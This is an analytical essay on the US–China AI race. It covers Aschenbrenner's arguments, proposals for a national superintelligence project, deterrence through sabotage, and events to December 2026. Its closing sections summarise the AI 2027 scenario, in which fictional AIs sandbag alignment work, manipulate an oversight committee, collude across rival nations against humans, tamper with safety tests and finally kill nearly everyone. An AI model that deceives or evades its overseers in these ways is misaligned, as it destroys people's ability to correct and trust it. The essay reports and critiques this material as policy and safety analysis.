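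Arbel and Tokson agree with Aschenbrenner that AI knowledge spreads easily, but they use this to argue against him. They argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Tighter security at the labs wouldn't have prevented this, because selling a model shows rivals what is possible. Aschenbrenner's lead in algorithms would therefore last only if the leader kept its best systems off the market, which a government project could do more easily than a company that needs customers.

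Some leads do last, and Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Rivals have stayed behind in both for decades because the advantage lies in factories and long experience. This favours a policy based on chips and power stations over one based on secrecy. Amodei's version of the plan, which Mateusz quotes, takes the first approach. A coalition of democracies would keep advanced chips from its adversaries, build clear military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join.

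### A dictator who can't be overthrown

Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who wins because AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, but robots built to obey one leader would do neither. Loyal AIs could also examine every citizen for dissent, with almost perfect lie detection.

Aschenbrenner says his argument doesn't rest on American values being better. Because he doesn't know what the right values are, he trusts societies that can notice their mistakes and change course. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but points to the camps in Xinjiang, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the lifting of limits on Xi Jinping's rule.

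This is probably the most solid step of the argument, since a government would need only machines good enough to police its own population, not a leap in weapons. But the same reasoning applies to anyone who commands the robots, including an American president. Aschenbrenner writes that the temptation to use such power would be terrible for whoever held it, and puts his hope in the American founders' constitutional checks. Mateusz is less confident. He lists a small ruling group of officials and AI builders among the likely results of a race, and thinks it could erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

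Aschenbrenner's remedy also addresses only part of this fear. Once it is clear that the US will win, he would have it offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology's spread. The Party could still automate its police and make its rule permanent at home, so an American victory would only prevent it from imposing that rule on other countries. How likely it would be to do so without an American victory depends again on whether a country with a lead in AI can overpower a nuclear state.

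### Why he expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also understand what they could win with it. Each would then worry that the other was secretly building AGI, and that worry alone would be enough to break the agreement.

*Situational Awareness* compares an agreement on AI with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union made large cuts to their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. That agreement was stable, because a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained almost nothing when the other could still destroy it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be unstable, because the first country to build some in secret could dictate to everyone else. The essay likens AI to the second case, and adds that climate treaties, which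 should have been much easier, have not gone well.

The distinction is useful, but which case AI resembles depends on how much a country can gain by cheating before anyone notices. Suppose a country cheats for six months. If a century of progress takes ten years, the country ends up five years ahead in technology, which is a serious advantage but leaves the other side time to respond. If the century takes one year, the country ends up 50 years ahead and the treaty was worthless. His breakout argument therefore depends on the same very fast explosion as his claim that months could be decisive.

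Cheating would also be hard to hide if it needed anything near the 100 gigawatts he expects the largest clusters to use, unless it happened in a data centre that also served customers.

Part of the disagreement about treaties is about alignment. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner describes controlling superhuman AI as an unsolved but solvable problem and writes, "I am not a doomer." The race he describes is in effect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. At a higher risk of disaster, the same race becomes a trust problem, in which each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. Someone much more worried than Aschenbrenner could therefore accept everything he says about China and still put a verified halt first.

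### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner rules out a treaty and looks for safety in the size of the American lead. He expects the US will have to slow down at some point in the intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can trust its systems. It could instead keep going and spend much of its compute on alignment research, but this may use up as much of the lead. If progress is proportional to compute, giving half the compute to alignment for a year also uses up about six months of the lead.

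A country two years ahead can halt for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country only two months ahead would end the halt four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the country with the shorter lead wouldn't halt at all, and would race "no holds barred" towards AI vastly smarter than people.

In earlier scenarios the danger came mainly from the technology and the firms that built it, and a government could in principle have ordered them to stop. In Situational Awareness there were two ways to fail. If the US lost the race, a dictatorship might rule for good. If it won narrowly, both countries would have rushed through the most dangerous period, while new weapons kept upsetting the balance between them and each was tempted to destroy the other's data centres. Aschenbrenner noted that forecasts of AGI and of China's readiness to invade Taiwan both pointed to about 2027, and thought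 the race might play out during a world war.

He rejects a pause in *V. Parting Thoughts*, where he sums up his position as "AGI realism", because it would protect against the second danger but expose the US to the first. He also gives misaligned AI a smaller part than Cotra did. Judging by history, he thinks the greatest threat to human survival from AGI is new means of mass killing, such as those North Korea's bioweapons programme could develop with millions of superintelligences.

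The 2013 race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader with a bigger margin chooses more safety. But someone has to decide to use the lead for safety, and in the Intelligence Rising games no team ever accepted the facilitator's offer to delay. Aschenbrenner's own argument makes that decision harder, because a president who has just learned that mere months could be decisive would have to give up six of them. The president would also have only an estimate of the lead, because the foreign programme would be secret. If the estimate ran from three months to 24, the president could safely give up only three.

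Arbel and Tokson question whether anyone can win the AI race. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but weapons research has no such end because each advance spreads and a rival matches it. They think the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. They call such an attack on a peaceful competitor a moral abomination, and think politicians who talk of winning should say whether this is what they mean.

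Aschenbrenner has something like a finish line, the moment when China sees that it will lose and accepts the deal. He models the deal on the US offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But that bargain worked on countries without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union and China kept their arsenals, so the precedent fits a future Iran much better than it fits Beijing. The approach to that point would also be the most dangerous time. He grants in a note that countries about to fall permanently behind would have a big incentive to attack the leader's computers first.

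A lead could also become permanent if AI improved itself faster and faster. Arbel and Tokson consider this the strongest argument for a durable lead but doubt it, because returns in technology usually diminish and rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Under steady exponential growth, the relative lead would stay constant. If AI ability doubled every three months in both countries, a country six months ahead would stay four times as capable. That ratio would grow only if the growth rate kept rising or the leading country used its advantage to hold the other back.

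### If the gap stays at a few months

R1 came out four months after o1. If the gap were still about that size when the intelligence explosion began, a six-month halt would leave the US two months behind, and Aschenbrenner's safety margin would not exist.

How much of his argument holds depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If it produced a century of progress in ten years, which is fairly slow by his standards, a four-month lead would be worth a little over three years of technology. Neither country could disarm the other, and cheating on a treaty would gain too little to wreck it. Coming second would be bad, but a country could recover from it. If the century took 20 months or less, four months would be worth at least the 20 years at the lower end of his Gulf War estimate. That would greatly strengthen his claims about decisive advantage and breakout, and his case for fearing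 a close race, but the US would have no time for alignment and China would have a strong reason to attack first.

Racing is unnecessary if AI advances slowly and doesn't bring safety if it advances quickly. Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators holds at either speed, since a government can automate its police whether or not it leads the world. His argument that a close race is the worst time to be careless also holds, although a reader who accepts it might reasonably conclude that the US should try harder for a deal with China.

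Aschenbrenner argued that the US could widen the gap with China by building power stations and computing clusters at home and by guarding its AI labs as it guards nuclear secrets. He thought the US had 12 to 24 months to secure the labs before key breakthroughs leaked to China, and that period ended in June 2026.

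## The proposal for a national superintelligence project, 2024–2026

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI, partly because he doubted that any private company could guard its work as closely as the US guards nuclear secrets. In a summary for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected this to happen by 2027 or 2028 and wrote, "No startup can handle superintelligence." He called the future programme "The Project".

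His other reasons followed from his view of superintelligence as a weapon. He compared leaving it to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and wanted a chain of command that ended with elected officials. He also thought a single national project could use a lead to work on safety, which companies racing one another would find hard to do. He expected officials to ignore the subject until something frightened them and then act suddenly, much as they did with Covid.

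He was vaguer about what The Project would look like. The companies might merge, or they might work for the Pentagon as aircraft makers do, so even modest arrangements could count as "some form of" government project. Money was not the main obstacle. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4 percent of American output, which would now be about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that investors had already committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, a private data-centre venture. The argument for a state project therefore rests on security and control.

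### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The timing alone doesn't show that the essay led to the recommendation.

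The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task," according to MeriTalk. The first half of the definition matches how most researchers use the term, but the second half is close to superintelligence. Congress could not have told from this definition which of the two it would be funding.

The Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority but proposed no specific investment plan. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Army, by contrast, ran the original Manhattan Project.

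The commissioners gave little public evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That comparison covers many fields and doesn't show whether Beijing was trying to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power, which is a reason to go first whether or not anyone else is racing. Kuiken came nearest to a claim about China when he said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed," but that was only an impression.

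Almost two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned the US against provoking the race it feared.

### What it would take to secure one

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how such a project could succeed, interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading labs. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) are more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner because they think the US has no lead to protect until it secures its labs. American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies have no such limit, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than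 Washington does. Faster research in poorly secured labs could then help China as much as the US.

The brothers toured a data centre, built for about $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The operators thought this weakness would be cheap to fix.

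Sabotage would also make theft easier, so protecting a model's weights requires protecting the building that holds them. If the US put its best model in one fortified site and a rival disabled the site, the project would have to either stop, and perhaps lose the race, or move to a less secure data centre where the rival could steal the weights.

Several teams had studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to this standard and tentatively concluded that they couldn't. The project would need new buildings, preferably far from cities, and new suppliers. Many electrical parts come from China, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small controller chips that supervise servers even when the servers are off. Replacing these suppliers would take years, yet the brothers thought the government might have to break ground within months. It could not build in secret, because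 the project's energy use would reveal it. They expected China to respond by speeding up its own AI work and by attacking, and concluded that the project would have to sabotage Chinese AI work from the first day.

Harris and Harris would have the Energy Department supervise the project and the companies run it. The big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, so private investors would pay for most of the AI and share in the profits. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control. The brothers borrowed ideas from the nuclear chain of command, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision. They also suggested that nobody should question a highly persuasive model alone. They feared that without such rules, a political appointee with a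 four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history.

Readers can't check much of this because most of the sources are anonymous and the brothers blacked out many passages, including how the $20,000 attack works. Their evidence that China was already racing also looks weak. It is mainly a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they convert to $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices. The usual conversion gives $137 billion. The adjustment makes sense for wages and concrete but not for imported chips. Even the higher figure is less than the American cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 alone, and China could use the same reasoning to conclude that Stargate is a weapons programme.

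They also have to explain why the US should start a project that they expect to provoke attacks. They answer that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same attacks with less protection. This is plausible if China would see a company's product as a weapon, but China would be much more likely to see an official project with a sabotage arm that way.

### The Manhattan Trap

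The Harris brothers dismissed cooperation because no security professional they interviewed took it seriously, and because chips that could monitor compliance were years away. Katzke and Futerman had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2024. They start from the race advocates' premise of a decisive advantage, and assume that governments understand it and put their own survival first. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race exposes any country that joins it to three dangers.

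The first danger is war, which could begin with a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the US might avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the US has no race to win. The US might try to keep the project secret, but it would be too large to hide. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, which requires a race so close that neither side has any time for safety. If China can steal the work by spying, the US loses its lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

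The second danger is losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or see the threat coming and intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The third danger, which Mateusz saw, is that the few people in charge of such an AI could undermine American democracy. A race makes this more likely because it pushes the project towards speed and secrecy, leaving less of the time and openness that democratic control needs.

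Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust problem with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, the builder gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so they conclude that a treaty could work with fairly imperfect inspections.

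That conclusion depends heavily on the 2. With the other payoffs unchanged, and b as the value of building alone, a country should hold back if p is above 1/(11 − b):

| Value of building alone | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 (their figure) | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No likelihood is enough |

Someone who thinks the US could build alone and keep control would choose a number near the bottom of the table, where a treaty either needs almost perfect inspections or is hopeless. The reply is that the three dangers also threaten a country that builds alone. Such a country would be under less pressure to hurry, though, so 2 may be too low.

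They also give an example in which racing is rational. The US puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if the US doesn't at 20 percent. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Even an imperfect treaty would remove this reason to build if it cut the 20 percent chance to below 10.

The weakest step is probably the claim that a country has no reason to race a rival that is unaware of the stakes. Aschenbrenner thought China had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, and a country can sensibly build a lead while its rival is still unaware. But a programme named after the Manhattan Project would probably alert China.

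The danger of war is also easy to overstate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, especially while most officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that states might take that risk, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An attack is therefore less likely while a project is being built than when it is close to success.

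On the third danger, Harris and Harris answer that a Chinese superintelligence would belong to Xi Jinping and have no democratic checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that either outcome is better than neither country building superintelligence.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticised the Commission's plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* objected that the plan assumes rivals will do nothing while the US builds something that could dominate them. Rivals have good reason to sabotage the project first, because a superintelligence would leave them at the mercy of the US if it kept control and endanger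 everyone if it did not. Hendrycks told Lawfare that the US could not assume it would have a substantial lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to disable the attempt. The responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally to missiles aimed at data centres. Burying the data centres would not protect them, because the work would take years and a rival could strike before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear in advance what would trigger each response, and allowing inspections.

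This kind of deterrence differs from a treaty because it relies on fear of sabotage instead of trust. It also differs from racing because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, it would slow both sides. Hendrycks pointed out to Harris and Harris that sabotage is less frightening when nobody is racing, because a country that loses a data centre can keep its weights safe and wait for repairs without needing to resume work somewhere less secure.

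The effect of sabotage depends on how concentrated AI development is. A cheap attack that closes one building for six months would set back a project with a single fortified site. American companies, however, have dozens of large campuses with several owners, so a cyberattack that shuts one for a few days achieves little. A national project that gathered the work in one place would therefore be easier to sabotage than the companies are now. This strengthens the case against the Commission's plan, but it also makes MAIM a less accurate description of the present.

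A rival also has to know when to act. Spy satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is hard to count and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A country might therefore bomb an ordinary commercial data centre, or wait until the intelligence explosion was over. Mutual assured destruction deters countries from using a weapon, whereas MAIM would have to deter them from research that also produces office software, and it isn't clear how anyone would decide which research to deter.

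In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a ballistic attack would be the only remaining threat. Deterrence would then be dangerously unstable, because each country would have to choose between letting its rival finish and starting a war. Covert interference with a rival's AI work seems quite likely, and the paper is a convincing warning about it. It gives much less reason to expect the interference to produce a lasting peace.

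### The record to December 2026

By December 2026, the US government had announced no project to build superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's political forecasts in May of that year and found that labs had not voluntarily merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, for such a project, and it had loosened export controls.

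The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that most resembles a national superintelligence project in name. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and put the Energy Department in charge, which the Harris brothers had also chosen. But the programme is meant to speed up research using AI, government supercomputers and federal scientific data. It has no mandate to build AGI or take over a company.

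Kuiken's idea of contracts has come closer to happening. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The total, at most $800 million, was less than 0.3 percent of what the cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure that year, so the military was far from the main customer.

One of these suppliers, Anthropic, then wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument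 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is about the question Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers raised, whether a company or the state should decide how to use a powerful AI. The Pentagon's position resembles theirs in that it would not let a private supplier set limits on military use. But they imagined the government drawing the leading labs closer as fear of China grew, whereas the Pentagon pushed away Anthropic, one of the strongest. The government also did not seize Claude or order Anthropic to hand it over.

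Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and nonbinding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

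On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) describes the change as a rebranding. So despite the accord's title, it covers the companies' existing work and doesn't commit anyone to build superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

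Under a nationalised project, the state would own the models, decide what to build and pay for it. In December 2026 the companies still did all three, and nothing like the fictional takeover of companies in *AI 2027* had happened. Trump did share the race narrative, and Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he combined it with light regulation and private ownership, which fits the Commission's idea of contracts better than its comparison with the Manhattan Project.

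Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until the end of 2028 to come true. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and in December it gave the six companies until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. With binding audits, the government would know more about the labs than it did when the Harris brothers complained that Beijing might know more than Washington. But the audits would still be regulation of private companies, and counting them as The Project would stretch even Aschenbrenner's loose definition.

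## AI 2027: how the rivalry decides the plot

Aschenbrenner set out the choice an American president might face during an intelligence explosion, but he didn't describe anyone making it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after his essay, did. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in 2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027, with a Chinese rival close behind. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, humans stay in control, but a small committee in the United States holds most of that control.

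### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 scenario, had since worked at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite their material, and the others credit him with the fun parts. His blog's praise for Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts therefore came from a colleague.

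Kokotajlo and his colleagues worked forward one period at a time, as he had in 2021, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote separate forecasts of compute, security, the speed of AI progress and the goals AIs might develop. They wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, and then wrote the other to show how things might go better from the same starting point.

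AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that neither ending is a recommendation. Lifland later explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) which parts he and his co-authors meant most seriously. On the large questions, such as when AGI arrives, whether it is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, they tried to give what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as the particular goals of their misaligned AI, which they gave only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. The month of a theft and the count in a vote are presumably also such details.

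AI 2027 is also much less certain about events from 2027 onward. Through the end of 2026, its story mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI does much of the research, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

### From China's awakening to the vote

The story uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. At 10x, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a 10x multiplier speeds up overall progress about 5x.

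| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent, the Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | |
| Mid-2026 | | Six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3x | |
| March 2027 | 4x | Running the stolen Agent-2 |
| June 2027 | 10x | |
| August 2027 | 25x | 10x, two months behind |
| September 2027 | 50x | Two months behind |

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Some of its chips are smuggled or old, and its own are about three years behind the best. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Party persuade him to commit to AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. The companies pool their ideas, then their chips, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear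 power plant. The chapter's title, "China Wakes Up", recalls Aschenbrenner's prediction that the Party would "wake up".

Pooling China's chips doesn't make up for weaker algorithms, so Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Its hackers think they could probably do it only once, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

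China waits until February 2027, then steals Agent-2. OpenBrain has just shown the model to American officials, one of whom suggests nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract, but they come too late to prevent the theft. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the White House quickly concludes that a state is responsible. How plausible the theft is depends on how well real companies protect their model weights.

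The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do little damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is by then at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and by May the company's researchers need security clearances. Some who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because of fears that they might leak. The theft therefore shrinks OpenBrain's lead and sidelines some of the people most likely to object to later developments.

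By August, OpenBrain's AIs are doing most of its research. China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, against 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies together. Washington tightens its export controls and draws up emergency plans to give other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act and to bomb China's data centres. American diplomats think about a treaty, but the government prefers to extend its lead. China wants a treaty, but its approaches to the Americans fail.

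In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies each think about 50 times as fast as a person. Its training mostly rewarded success on hard tasks. Only a small part was about honesty, and graders often couldn't tell an honest answer from one that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ends up misaligned and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tests of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the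 story's words, a one-sided pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future."

In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress sends out subpoenas, and leaders in Europe, India, Israel, Russia and China call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Those who want to continue tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the US lead over China, unless the US attacked China's data centres or signed a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

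The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. If the same ten people vote both times, only two have to change sides.

### What a two-month lead buys

The committee feared that a pause would let DeepCent catch up. By the story's numbers, if OpenBrain stopped for two months in August, DeepCent would keep working at 10x and make about 20 months of ordinary progress on algorithms. That amounts to about ten months of ordinary AI progress once compute is counted, enough to erase OpenBrain's lead.

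OpenBrain might have somewhat longer before DeepCent catches up. Its multiplier rose from 10x in June to 25x in August, so if the rise was steady, it made about 35 months of ordinary progress on algorithms in those two months. DeepCent would need three and a half months to match that if it stayed at 10x, and two months if it sped up as OpenBrain had. It has about half of OpenBrain's compute, so it would probably take longer than OpenBrain did. A halt that began in August could therefore last between two and three and a half months before DeepCent caught up, well short of the six months Aschenbrenner thought the US might need.

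By October, a halt would help a rival more, even if the rival were still two months behind. It would be roughly where OpenBrain was in August, progressing at 25 times the ordinary rate, so a two-month halt would give it about 50 months of ordinary progress, more than double the earlier figure.

AI 2027 measures the lead in months of AI research, which don't convert directly into weapons. Officials in the story worry that a six-month lead could leave the trailing country blind and defenceless against cyberattack. Nobody shows that a two-month lead would be enough, but the committee acts as if losing it would be a disaster.

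Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* doubts that the multipliers would get so large so soon, because AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. The reviewer calculated that OpenBrain would have only about 25 top-end chips for experiments per AI coder, and thought it would do better to run fewer coders and more experiments. On this view, AI that could do all the coding would make a company's AI research 1.2 to 3 times as fast. If DeepCent's multiplier were 3x, a two-month halt by OpenBrain would give DeepCent six months of progress on algorithms instead of 20, so OpenBrain could stop at much less risk.

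The low end of that range now looks wrong. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, mostly because of AI. But the review's point about experiments still matters for the 25x and 50x figures, and most of the committee's dilemma depends on those figures.

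### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. By November Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure the committee sees only evidence that encourages trust.

DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the US could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

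In AI 2027, the leaders can't stop in September and October because China is too close, and by November they won't stop because China is further behind. Together, these arguments can be used to justify continuing with nearly any lead. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which counts on the US using a long lead to be careful. The players of Intelligence Rising never accepted a delay either.

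During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both governments let AI run their weapons programmes and build special zones full of robot factories. By this time DeepCent's AI has recognised what Agent-5 is doing, because it would have done the same, and the two countries' AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

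In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal. Both countries will replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which the two sides' AIs design together and which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The governments accept, and international monitoring ensures that both install Consensus-1. But the new AI serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

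### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them contradicting one another. Agent-4 has learned a great deal about how AI minds work and hidden it to use on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't plot without the researchers noticing.

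Safer-1 is also slower, barely managing to speed up AI research 20x when Agent-4 had reached 70x. By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of about the same ability, so the slowdown has erased OpenBrain's lead, as opponents of the slowdown said it would.

The US still comes out ahead because the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The White House had planned this in August, but opponents of a slowdown didn't mention it. The companies' leaders accept in return for roles in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, its newest model, Safer-3, speeds up AI research 200x, compared with 150x for DeepCent's AI.

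China expects this and wants both countries to slow down. It is also considering war if it can't get an agreement. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts the other to comply. The talks fail, and the US then tightens its export controls again.

In February the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It lists three options: hold back and let China win, race until the US can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses the second, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. In April, when OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, some of its alignment researchers beg for more time, but they don't get it because DeepCent is so close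 behind.

DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without losing more ground. At a summit in June, the Americans warn the Chinese that DeepCent's model is probably faking good behaviour and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. It does run tests designed by the American AI, and the results look fine, perhaps because the Chinese model tampered with them.

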